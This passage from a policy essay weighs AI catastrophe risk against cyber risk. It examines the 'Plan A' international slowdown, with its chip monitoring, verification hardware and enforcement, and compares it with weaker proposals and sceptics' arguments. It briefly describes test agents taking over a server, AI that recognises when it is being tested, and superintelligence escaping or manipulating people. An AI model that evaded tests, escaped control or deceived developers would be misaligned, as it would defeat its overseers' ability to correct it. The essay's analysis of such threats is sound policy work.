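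The two uncertainties also multiply. If a risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1% over a decade, and a programme could remove 0.1% to 10% of it, the programme would be worth between $330 million and $3.3 trillion to the United States, at $10 million a life. The ranges for risk and effectiveness are invented, but neither is wider than the disagreements described above. A measure could also make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear nonproliferation would.

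A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a deeper difficulty. A government can't estimate what a measure achieves unless it knows what would happen without it. This is easy with asteroids, because an asteroid stays on course unless somebody diverts it. But AI companies already try to make their products reliable and controllable because customers want that, so some of what a government paid for might have happened anyway, and nobody can say how much.

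Ordinary cybersecurity has a similar problem, but insurers can deal with it better by comparing the losses of thousands of companies that keep offline backups with those of thousands that don't. Researchers studying AI catastrophe can measure only intermediate results. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety measure that reliably produced improvements like this would deserve more money than one that didn't. But no one knows how much lower the chance of extinction is when a test result improves, and it could be no lower at all if the system recognises when people are testing it.

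One comparison in the 2026 survey resembles an estimate of effect. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 eight percentage points lower if AI progress is slow than if it is rapid. That whole difference can't be attributed to a policy of slowing down. Progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be harder than expected, and that world would differ in other ways from one where governments had held back a technology that was ready to advance.

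## Proposals to slow or halt AI development

Nobody knows how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe, but several groups want governments to prepare for one. The most detailed proposal is probably the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes Plan A, a year-by-year course of action in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but doesn't predict it, and puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

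### How Plan A would work

In the Plan A scenario, an American president offers China a deal in 2029. The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if one of them tries to cheat. A contributor to the project explains the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and Daniel Kokotajlo adds details in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

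1. The governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Both governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records help inspectors trace the rest. The project expects them to find about 98.5%.
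3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's sites. Monitoring devices show what the chips are doing.
4. They open up the research. Data centres that train models publish their activity logs and training methods, so that outside scientists and rival companies can look for danger. Model weights stay secret.
5. They limit how capable new models can be, and raise the limit in both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment under close guard, and the pause can continue for as long as the problem remains unsolved.
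6. They make new data centres easy to destroy. New chips need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that either side could put the other's out of action without attacking its home territory.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check the results. Countries with large AI programmes or a role in making chips would join over the first year or two.

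The monitoring devices have to distinguish training a model from serving customers. Plan A does this partly by removing the fast network that connects racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. During training, racks constantly exchange updates to the whole model, but a rack serving customers sends out little more than text. If inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send, making ordinary training impractically slow. The limit is less effective against training methods that exchange updates rarely, and researchers don't yet know how well those methods would work for the largest models.

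The deal includes destroying new data centres because companies would otherwise keep adding chips during the slowdown, which would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo thinks that if it collapsed in 2033, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month.

The equipment is cheap compared with the data centres it would monitor. The paper estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, so about a month of falling prices would offset a 3% rise. The larger drawbacks are the delay to more capable AI and the risk of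 letting a rival switch off part of the economy.

Kokotajlo lists five dangers that Plan A should reduce. He worries most about loss of control, followed by the concentration of power in a few companies or one government, war between great powers, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists and other weak actors. Cyberattacks by criminals are a form of misuse, which he considers mostly manageable except for biological weapons. He would counter misuse by strengthening society's defences and training models to refuse dangerous requests, and he admits that this is the least satisfying part of the plan.

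### Weaker and stronger proposals

Most recent proposals ask for much less. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included chief executives and chief scientists. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* later put the number at 1,224. The signers want the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they don't ask for a pause. They want "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

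The signers turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary but think no single company can risk one.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments.

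Later that month President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These promises are not legally binding, and none of them limits how fast a company can develop AI.

Kokotajlo has also become more interested in a slowdown that the United States could start alone. He tentatively suggests that AI companies should use at most 20% of their computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. He thinks research and training now take up perhaps half, and that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He also thinks China would gain little, because its developers copy many of their ideas from American companies.

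A full shutdown, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, is at the other end of the scale. In the project's version, people could keep using existing AI systems but not create new ones. The project is sympathetic to the idea but prefers Plan A, mainly because it expects a shutdown agreement to break down sooner.

| Proposal | What it would limit | For how long | Who would enforce it | Main danger its supporters cite |
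|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing about the pace of development | Not applicable | The companies themselves | Superintelligence, judging by its title |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet; it would create the means to limit automated AI development | Not applicable | Governments, if they later used those means | AI research that advances faster than safeguards |
| Amodei's three steps | The pace of progress, if companies and governments agree | As long as they agree | Companies at first, with outside evaluators | AI systems that improve themselves |
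| Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule | Computing power for research and training | Open-ended | The American government | Loss of control and concentrated power |
| Plan A | Training, research and the capability of new models | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Each government, with inspection by the others | Loss of control, concentrated power and war |
| Plan S | All new models | Indefinitely | Governments | Loss of control |

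The risk of cyberattacks alone can justify the accord's auditors and Amodei's resident evaluators. For example, an outsider at OpenAI in June 2026 might have objected when staff let a test continue after its agents had taken over a server. The proposals lower in the table need a justification other than cyberattacks.

### What cyber risk alone could justify

Suppose a developer learns that its test agents can reach the internet and needs two weeks to fix the fault. Pausing would cost the developer and its customers $20 million a day, or $280 million. If continuing has a 5% chance of causing an attack as expensive as NotPetya, which cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $500 million, so the pause is worthwhile. A year's pause would cost $7.3 billion, and the 50 weeks after the repair would prevent very little. All these figures except NotPetya's are invented, but they illustrate why cyber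 risk supports a pause with a clear end. OpenAI's first pauses in July 2026 were of this kind.

The American government has already restricted access to some AI models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Kokotajlo attributes the action against Anthropic to officials' fear that users could get around the safeguards. Someone who dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe, and saw no danger in training the next model, could still have supported the suspension because it kept a dangerous tool away from possible attackers.

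An international halt is much harder to justify by cyber risk. At 1% of GDP, the cost used earlier to calculate break-even points, a halt would cost the United States $280 billion a year. That is 13 times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded in 2025, and four times the losses experts expect in 2031 if AI advances rapidly. To break even, the halt would have to prevent 28 attacks as costly as NotPetya each year, or 28,000 deaths valued at $10 million each.

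Cyberattacks could conceivably do that much harm. An attack that stopped all work in a tenth of the American economy for about five weeks would cost nearly $280 billion in lost output, not counting deaths caused by hospitals losing power. Better AI might make such an attack possible for groups that cannot carry one out today.

A halt would be an inefficient way to prevent harm from cyberattacks. Attackers would keep the models they had already downloaded, so a halt could prevent only the additional harm that later models would do. Defenders would also lose the better tools they were expecting. In deciding whether a halt is worthwhile, a government should count only the harm that would remain after cheaper measures. Suppose cyberattacks cost $300 billion a year, and offline backups, staged releases and faster repairs could prevent two-thirds of that for $30 billion. The remaining $100 billion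 would not justify a halt that cost $280 billion.

Cyber risk might justify a temporary halt. If new models could find security flaws much faster than anyone could repair them, a few months' delay by every leading developer could do more good than harm. Preventing an attack that killed a large share of humanity would justify much stronger measures. But if AI caused such an attack, it would by definition be an AI catastrophe, so the case for those measures would no longer rest on cyber risk alone.

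Plan A's sympathisers do not claim that it makes sense for ordinary dangers. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon and takes the plan seriously, but says that people who disagree with that forecast should oppose it.

People don't have to expect extinction to support a deal, though. Kokotajlo argues that a national security official who dismissed loss of control should still want one, because a president or company with the only superintelligence could end American democracy, and rivals might start a war to prevent that. These outcomes would be terrible even if humans remained in charge. They are very different from a wave of ransomware, and they depend as much as loss of control does on AI becoming extraordinarily powerful. People's views of Plan A should therefore depend more on how powerful they expect AI to become than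 on whether they expect it to turn against its makers.

### Lost benefits and the danger of going too slowly

Slowing AI down could delay medical treatments and economic growth. The AI Futures Project replies that even with its slowdown, change would be extremely fast by today's standards. The economy would roughly double every year in the 2030s because AI as good as top experts could do most jobs cheaply. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already expect AI to be that powerful. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that progress will be gradual, the limit on capability would rarely hold anyone back, so it would delay few benefits. But companies would still have to publish their research methods, and governments would still have made their data centres vulnerable to a rival, for no good reason.

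Supporters of the plan accept that delay has its own dangers. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms control agreements often don't last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might also happen while the world waited for AI that could help prevent it. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

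### Who would hold the power?

A system that monitors almost every AI chip could also be used to monitor the people who use AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, warns that governments would be able to read nearly everything that passed through AI systems, at a time when most business and politics would be conducted through them. The plan sets aside some chips for services that keep no record of what users ask. But the critique cites a limit of 100,000 chips with guaranteed privacy, compared with up to 100 billion without it, which is about one chip in a million.

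Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it allowed far more private use and dropped its ban on releasing the weights of more advanced models. He also expects worse surveillance if a single company or government wins the race, whereas Plan A lets several countries catch up and lets the public see how companies train their models. That is a fair reply to people who think the race will produce one winner. But a government could still sign the version with more privacy and remove that privacy later, and according to the critique, nothing in the plan would prevent this.

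Another objection in the critique is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. At one point in the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's research, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree. A government might hesitate to let a rival destroy its data centres without knowing how the two would resolve smaller disagreements. Kokotajlo concedes the lack of structure and invites better ideas, but thinks even this deal is safer than none.

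### Rivals that refuse or cheat

China may not want the deal. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders would sign once they realised they were losing the race, but the critique argues that they probably won't see it that way, since the American lead is only about eight months and China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the countries hosting the data centres would all demand something in return. Kokotajlo answers that diplomats could find willing hosts by offering money and influence. This is plausible for Mongolia but less convincing for Taiwan, because the deal could hardly work without its factories.

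If China does sign, it could still hide some chips. The project considers a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station and calculates that the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who finds this too optimistic should be more worried about the present situation, because if a small hidden effort could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with vastly more chips could do it in months. Fear of cheating is therefore a poor reason to prefer an unrestricted race, though this doesn't show that the deal would be safe.

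The threat to destroy data centres may also fail to deter anyone. A country that switched off its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and might ignore a violation to protect its economy. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar that detects a launch within minutes, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a new training method was dangerous. Kokotajlo wants any country that carries out the threat to suffer too, so that nobody uses it in a trade dispute. He accepts that governments might hesitate over a danger that seemed unlikely, and his greatest fear is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be catastrophic.

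### Could a slowdown increase the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably make a catastrophe more likely, partly because it would concentrate the market. Plan A avoids part of this problem by letting many companies reach the same level. But it depends heavily on one agreement, and they warn about this kind of brittleness.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a more specific way the plan could backfire. If the deal collapsed and governments hadn't destroyed the chips accumulated during it, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than the one the deal had postponed. Forethought notes that this matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, but little to someone who is already almost certain of it.

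Two people could agree about the weaknesses of a deal to slow or halt AI development and still disagree about signing it, because they differ on how risky it is to have no deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds and 70% if it collapses. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 60% should support the deal unless its chance of collapse is above about 85%. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 10% should reject it if its chance of collapse is above about 8%.

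One remedy is to ban new data centres but let companies improve their software, so that a collapse would leave no stockpile of chips. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version because people can destroy chips but cannot unlearn an algorithm, and because a safe design might need ten times as much computing power as a dangerous one.

### Building verification before anyone needs it

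Governments could not yet verify a slowdown in AI development. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring devices would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028. If a serious effort started in October 2026, the devices would be ready between October 2027 and October 2028, just in time on that forecast. If governments waited a year for clearer evidence, the devices would be ready between October 2028 and October 2029, and negotiating an agreement and installing them would take additional time. People who expect slower progress can justify waiting longer, but they may not find out that they were wrong until it is too late to prepare.

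The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments and companies during an AI crisis. The American and Chinese players quite often agree to shut down AI worldwide, but usually only after a superintelligent system has escaped. The games are weak evidence about superintelligence because they reflect their designers' assumptions, but they are somewhat better evidence that political leaders might accept measures in an emergency that they had refused to consider a year earlier.

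Waiting also makes it harder to find the chips. The Chinese government may not know where chips smuggled into China are, and it would then be unable to prove that it was keeping an agreement, even if it wanted to. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

Cyberattacks are unlikely to prompt work on verification hardware, because people respond to an attack by repairing whatever failed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt its server and planned better monitoring, and the incident created no need for a device that could inspect a Chinese data centre. The action against Anthropic's models shows that the American government can change its mind about AI quickly, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging. But officials could stop an American company from offering a model without new equipment. Verification hardware cannot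 be developed within weeks, even though political will can appear that quickly.

Without the equipment, governments would still have crude options, and *total research transparency would be nice* describes how Plan A itself could begin with a hasty stopgap deal and improve from there. Governments could have large data centres switched off, which inspectors could confirm fairly easily because the sites would use almost no electricity. But this would also cut off the hospitals and companies that use them. The equipment would let governments stop dangerous training while everyone else carried on working, so without it they might have to choose between a total shutdown and no restriction at all.

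Preparing for a slowdown is also far cheaper than carrying one out. Suppose the preparation costs the United States $5 billion and there is a 5% chance that governments ever use it. At $10 million a life, it breaks even if using it would lower the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. The superforecasters put that risk at 0.38% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, so the required reduction is less than 1% of the first estimate and 2.5% of the second. People who would reject Plan A could therefore support building the equipment to verify it, unless they thought that having the equipment would tempt governments to misuse it.

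Some of this work has other uses, since a record of where chips go also helps catch smugglers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists verification technology among the policies governments are unlikely to regret. IFP recommends that American officials use AI talks with China to agree on guidelines and prepare verification measures. The two governments agreed to such talks in September 2026, and their next exchange is due by November.

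## Whether overlap supports or undercuts giving extreme scenarios priority

Officials might find it easier to fund verification equipment if it also helped them catch chip smugglers. People who fear an AI catastrophe often promote such co-benefits in the hope that governments will prepare for one. People who think the danger is exaggerated conclude from the same overlap that governments can leave extreme scenarios out of their plans. Both conclusions need further premises, some of which are weak.

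### The case for planning around the worst outcome

Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, surveyed dangers ranging from pandemics and nuclear war to AI. He agrees with longtermists that people should prevent such catastrophes for the sake of the far future, but he doubts that this reason will move many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years from now by 25% a year, and lives saved 100 years from now by 8% a year. At those rates, saving one person today is worth as much as saving 87 people in 20 years or 2,200 people in a century. Baum therefore looked for other ways to win support, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

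1. Many people care little about the far future.
2. Almost all of the catastrophes he identifies could happen fairly soon, so preventing them would benefit people who are alive today.
3. Many actions that help prevent catastrophes also have co-benefits, or fit into work that people are already doing.
4. People support an action more readily when it brings them something they already want.
5. Advocates can therefore win support for most of these actions, covering most of the total risk, without mentioning the far future.

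Pandemics fit this argument best, because a better public health system helps in outbreaks of every size. Baum gives less support for it in the case of AI. He suggests that rules written for other technologies could provide a framework for regulating AI, and that an AI system designed to be safe could also help with other social problems.

The near-term benefits of preventing a catastrophe appeal only to people who think it could happen. If someone cares deeply about her grandchildren but considers extinction by AI a fantasy, only co-benefits could persuade her to pay for preventing it. This limits how many people the argument can persuade in AI policy, where people disagree more about how likely a catastrophe is than about how much future generations matter.

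Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public behind AI governance, give the fourth premise some support in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about job losses, damaged relationships and mental health. They checked this by testing messages on 1,063 people. But near-term framing can win supporters for the wrong measures. A voter who joins a campaign because of job losses will probably ask for job protection, which does almost nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its developer.

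Baum makes an exception for actions that demand a large sacrifice, such as deciding not to develop a dangerous technology at all. Without AI, people would lose its help with social problems it might have solved, and Baum thinks that only the far future may justify such a loss. His exception covers the AI proposals that people argue about most, such as a long halt, but it may be too broad. If Hubinger is right that the risk is above 10% within a decade, the deaths of people alive today would be enough to justify very large sacrifices. The far future is essential to the case when the risk is small or the sacrifice is extreme.

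Baum's estimate that advocates can deal with "probably a large majority" of the total risk in this way is also a judgement, and he lists calculating it among the priorities for future research. Even if advocates can easily win support for many actions, those actions could still leave most of the danger from AI in place.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that advocates can promote these measures, not that a government should give extreme scenarios priority. Overlap matters to that decision mainly when cyber risk alone doesn't quite justify a measure, because the co-benefits then offset part of its cost.

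Suppose that isolating AI models during development costs the United States $10 billion a year and prevents $8 billion of cyber damage. Preventing a catastrophe then has to justify only the remaining $2 billion. At $10 million a life, the measure would have to prevent 200 expected deaths a year, which means lowering the annual risk of extinction by 0.00006 percentage points. Without the cyber benefit, it would have to lower the risk by five times as much. Overlap therefore gives governments a good reason to count extreme scenarios when a measure's cyber benefits almost cover its cost, since they lose little if the fear is baseless.

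Baum thinks that if an action makes a catastrophe less likely, people's reasons for taking it don't matter for the outcome. That is true of a single action, such as building a food stockpile, but less true of one that people have to keep up for decades. A company that isolates its models only to keep hackers out may stop once it has better protection against hackers, even if its models have become more dangerous in other ways by then.

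### The case for leaving extreme scenarios out

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think governments should do nothing about extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they recommend a rule for choosing policies when nobody knows how large the risk is. With the conclusion that many sceptics draw from it, the argument is:

1. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it.
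2. Governments should therefore choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.
3. Such policies exist.
4. Governments can therefore make good AI policy without deciding how seriously to take extreme scenarios, and they should reject measures that make sense only if the danger is urgent, notably restrictions on AI development.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three kinds of "no regret" policy. Governments can protect institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. They can build the knowledge and staff that later policies will require. They can also set up direct defences that are useful whatever happens, including early warning systems and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents.

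These examples make the third premise convincing, but the conclusion requires the policies to be sufficient as well as useful. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that uncertainty works in both directions, and asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A stronger question is whether they would be adequate. Suppose that better backups, incident reports and whistleblower protection together remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. They would help whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, but if it is 10%, people would still face a 9% risk after the government had adopted all three.

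The rule that a policy must help even if the risk is negligible would also exclude much sensible caution. A family that knew its house would never burn down would lose money by buying fire insurance, but people buy it because they don't know that. Applied strictly, the rule excludes every precaution that costs more than its co-benefits are worth, however likely the disaster is, so it prejudges the question that was supposed to remain open.

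Narayanan and Kapoor also defend the rule on grounds of legitimacy, since a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They contrast a licence requirement for developing certain models, which restricts freedom, with extra funding for defences, which does not. This is a serious objection to licences and bans, but a weak one to alignment research or verification equipment, which use taxpayers' money but forbid nothing. Someone who accepts the principle could still support large budgets aimed only at catastrophe.

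The philosopher Huw Price would put the burden of proof on those who dismiss extreme scenarios. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because missing a real one is much worse. Price's very rough standard is commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction by AI is 38,000 times that rate, although a flight and a century of AI development are hardly comparable.

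Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their probabilities, while Price says that people who want to set a catastrophe aside must show that they are very unlikely to be wrong. Both demands are reasonable because they apply to different decisions. A government needs only modest evidence to study a danger, watch for warning signs and develop equipment it might need, but it needs much better evidence to ban companies from training a new model. Sceptics can reasonably ask for strong reasons before a ban, but their doubts do not justify leaving the scenario out of government planning.

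Narayanan and Kapoor also depart from their own rule. They cautiously recommend open model releases, wide access to AI for defenders, and several competing regulators, although they accept that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that changed its mind could merge its regulators within a few years, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

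Some sceptics go further and claim that ordinary policy is enough. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed a version of this claim about human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and poor foresight. In this version, AI could destroy humanity only with the help of such weaknesses, and people have other good reasons to correct them, so there is little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios. The argument for relying on cyber policy has the same structure, with weak computer security in place of human weakness.

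Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting familiar weaknesses would reduce many serious risks, but they argue that having one good reason to fix a weakness does not show that nothing else needs doing. People may also have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter most. In computer security, for example, an engineer who thinks only about criminals will look for ways into a network from outside, and may never ask what an AI system with legitimate access could do from inside.

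The argument can also become too broad to guide a government. If every bad decision about AI counts as human weakness, correcting human weakness would prevent every AI catastrophe by definition. "Good cybersecurity" can be defined just as broadly. If it includes keeping a superintelligence from deceiving its developers, it may well be enough, but no government's cyber budget funds that work today.

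### Suspicious convergence

Suppose a man who loves cycling has always said that a new cycle path would be the best way for his town to improve public health. When he learns that the town is short of money, he says the path is also the best way to save money. He may be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. This kind of coincidence is called "suspicious convergence", and it gives listeners a reason to suspect that he chose the conclusion first.

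Two aims can be closely related and still have different best options. Suppose a government is considering 20 measures to prepare for cyberattacks and an AI catastrophe. If the two aims were unrelated, the best measure against cyberattacks would have a 5% chance of also being the best against catastrophe. If they were so closely related that the best cyber measure was certain to be among the top five against catastrophe, and equally likely to be any of them, the chance would still be only 20%, even though the measure would always be a good one.

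Measures against climate change and air pollution show how this happens. Replacing coal with gas reduces air pollution by a factor of about 15, but only halves carbon emissions. Suppose that each year a coal plant causes 150 deaths through air pollution and emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A gas plant in its place would cause 10 deaths and emit 5 million tonnes, and wind turbines would cause almost no deaths or emissions. Suppose also that the same money can replace five coal plants with gas or three with wind.

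| What the money buys | Deaths prevented per year | Carbon dioxide avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in place of five coal plants | 700 | 25 million tonnes |
| Wind in place of three coal plants | 450 | 30 million tonnes |

The plant and cost figures are invented. Gas and wind both clean the air and slow climate change, so both belong on either list, but gas is better for the air and wind is better for the climate. The gap can be much wider, as with cutting the sulphur in diesel fuel, which is a very effective way to reduce air pollution but does little for the climate.

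A government that cares about both aims can add up each option's benefits instead of looking for one that is best for each aim. If saving a life is valued at $10 million, gas is the better purchase in this example unless avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth more than $500. The choice depends on how much weight the second aim deserves, and people disagree about the same question for an AI catastrophe.

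Advocates who worry about catastrophe invite this suspicion when they advertise the cyber benefits of their proposals. Someone who already wanted a large budget for alignment research may present it as protection against hijacked AI agents. The protection may be real, but ordinary defences such as email filters would probably stop more criminals for the same money. A useful test is to offer the advocate a cheaper way to get the same cyber benefit. If she still prefers her original measure, her real reason is catastrophe, and she should defend the measure on that basis.

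Sceptics do the same in reverse, finding that their own measures also deal with the danger they have been accused of neglecting. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Sophos, which sells cybersecurity, concluded in *When the attacker is an AI agent* that "Cybersecurity fundamentals still decide the outcome". In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want researchers and regulators to concentrate on problems such as surveillance and disinformation, and add that this would also counter existential risk in the longer term. Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that whatever works against bioterrorism today will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. Each of these claims is at least partly true, but the people making them had chosen their measures beforehand.

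We can test sceptics by asking what they would recommend if they learned that the risk of catastrophe was 10%. If their recommendations stayed the same, their estimate of the risk could not have been the reason for them. Narayanan and Kapoor do reasonably well on this test, because they have said they would reconsider their framework if AI stopped behaving like a normal technology. Kokotajlo does reasonably well on the opposite test, since he offers national security officials a separate argument for Plan A and admits that the plan handles misuse less well than loss of control.

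A claim that invites suspicion of bias can still be right. Convergence is also less surprising when there are few options to choose from, or when one option is outstanding. Whistleblower protection, for example, could rank near the top of both lists. Modest claims deserve little suspicion. It is easy to believe that separating test agents from the internet is excellent protection against cyberattacks and fairly good protection against catastrophe.

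Some people reply that results against conventional cyberattacks are the best guide available. Researchers can test whether a safeguard stops intrusions but not whether it prevents extinction, so one that clearly works against a similar danger may be a better choice than one supported only by a chain of guesses. This is a good reason to value cyber evidence when two safeguards otherwise look equally promising. It becomes weaker as the dangers become less alike, since success against criminals is weak evidence of success against an AI system that can interfere with repairs.

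If cyber policy matters mainly because it lowers the chance of catastrophe, people who rely on conventional evidence in this way should also favour the parts that lower it most. They would put protecting model weights and isolating test agents before preventing credit card fraud. An advocate who recommends the standard cyber budget unchanged has probably not asked which parts of it would help against a catastrophe.

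### The same measures in a different order

The previous examples concern which measure is best. Two governments that intend to adopt all the same measures can still follow very different policies, because they may disagree about which to start with, how much to spend on each and how soon to finish.

Suppose a country has one team of security engineers to strengthen security at its hospitals and its AI companies. The hospitals would take two years, and the work would then prevent $6 billion of cyber damage a year. The AI companies would take six months, and the work would then prevent $1 billion a year. If the team starts with the AI companies, the hospitals wait six months longer, which costs $3 billion. If it starts with the hospitals, the AI companies wait two years longer, which costs $2 billion. A government concerned only with cyberattacks should therefore start with the hospitals.

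Now suppose that better security at the AI companies also prevents $1 billion a year of expected harm from catastrophe. Leaving them until last then costs $4 billion, and the government should start with them. All these figures are invented. The government takes the same measures in either order, but the hospitals stay exposed for an extra six months if it starts with the AI companies, and the AI companies stay exposed for an extra two years if it starts with the hospitals.

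The scale of a measure can differ just as much. Both governments might fund alignment research, one with $50 million a year because it wants reliable software agents and the other with $5 billion because it fears losing control of them.

Richards and colleagues make a more careful sceptical argument, based on timing. They accept that superintelligence could in principle cause extinction, but they think people will see it coming. An AI system would need automated mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping before it could do without humans. Building these would take a long time, and people could intervene at every step. Governments could therefore deal with present harms now and give extinction a higher priority once these warning signs appeared.

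Swoboda and colleagues reply that such warning signs are much more useful before a superintelligence exists than afterwards. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion might get what it needed by trading on financial markets or manipulating people, without waiting for an automated economy. They assume that such abilities are possible, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. But waiting for a sign works only if the sign comes early enough to prepare, and the equipment to verify a slowdown could take up to two years to develop.

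### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Sceptics have a stronger reason to leave extreme scenarios out of the discussion if talking about them does harm. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money spent on one danger is not available for another. They accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile and that some of it would also help with present harms, but they object to making extinction a global priority. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also called fears of extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, including cyberattacks.

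The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI destroying humanity, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the answers.

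Hoes and Gilardi then asked people whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

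| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines in the earlier experiment | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 in February | Up 0.12, possibly by chance |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 in May, possibly by chance | Up 0.07, probably by chance |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 in May, just short of the usual standard of evidence | Up 0.11, probably by chance |

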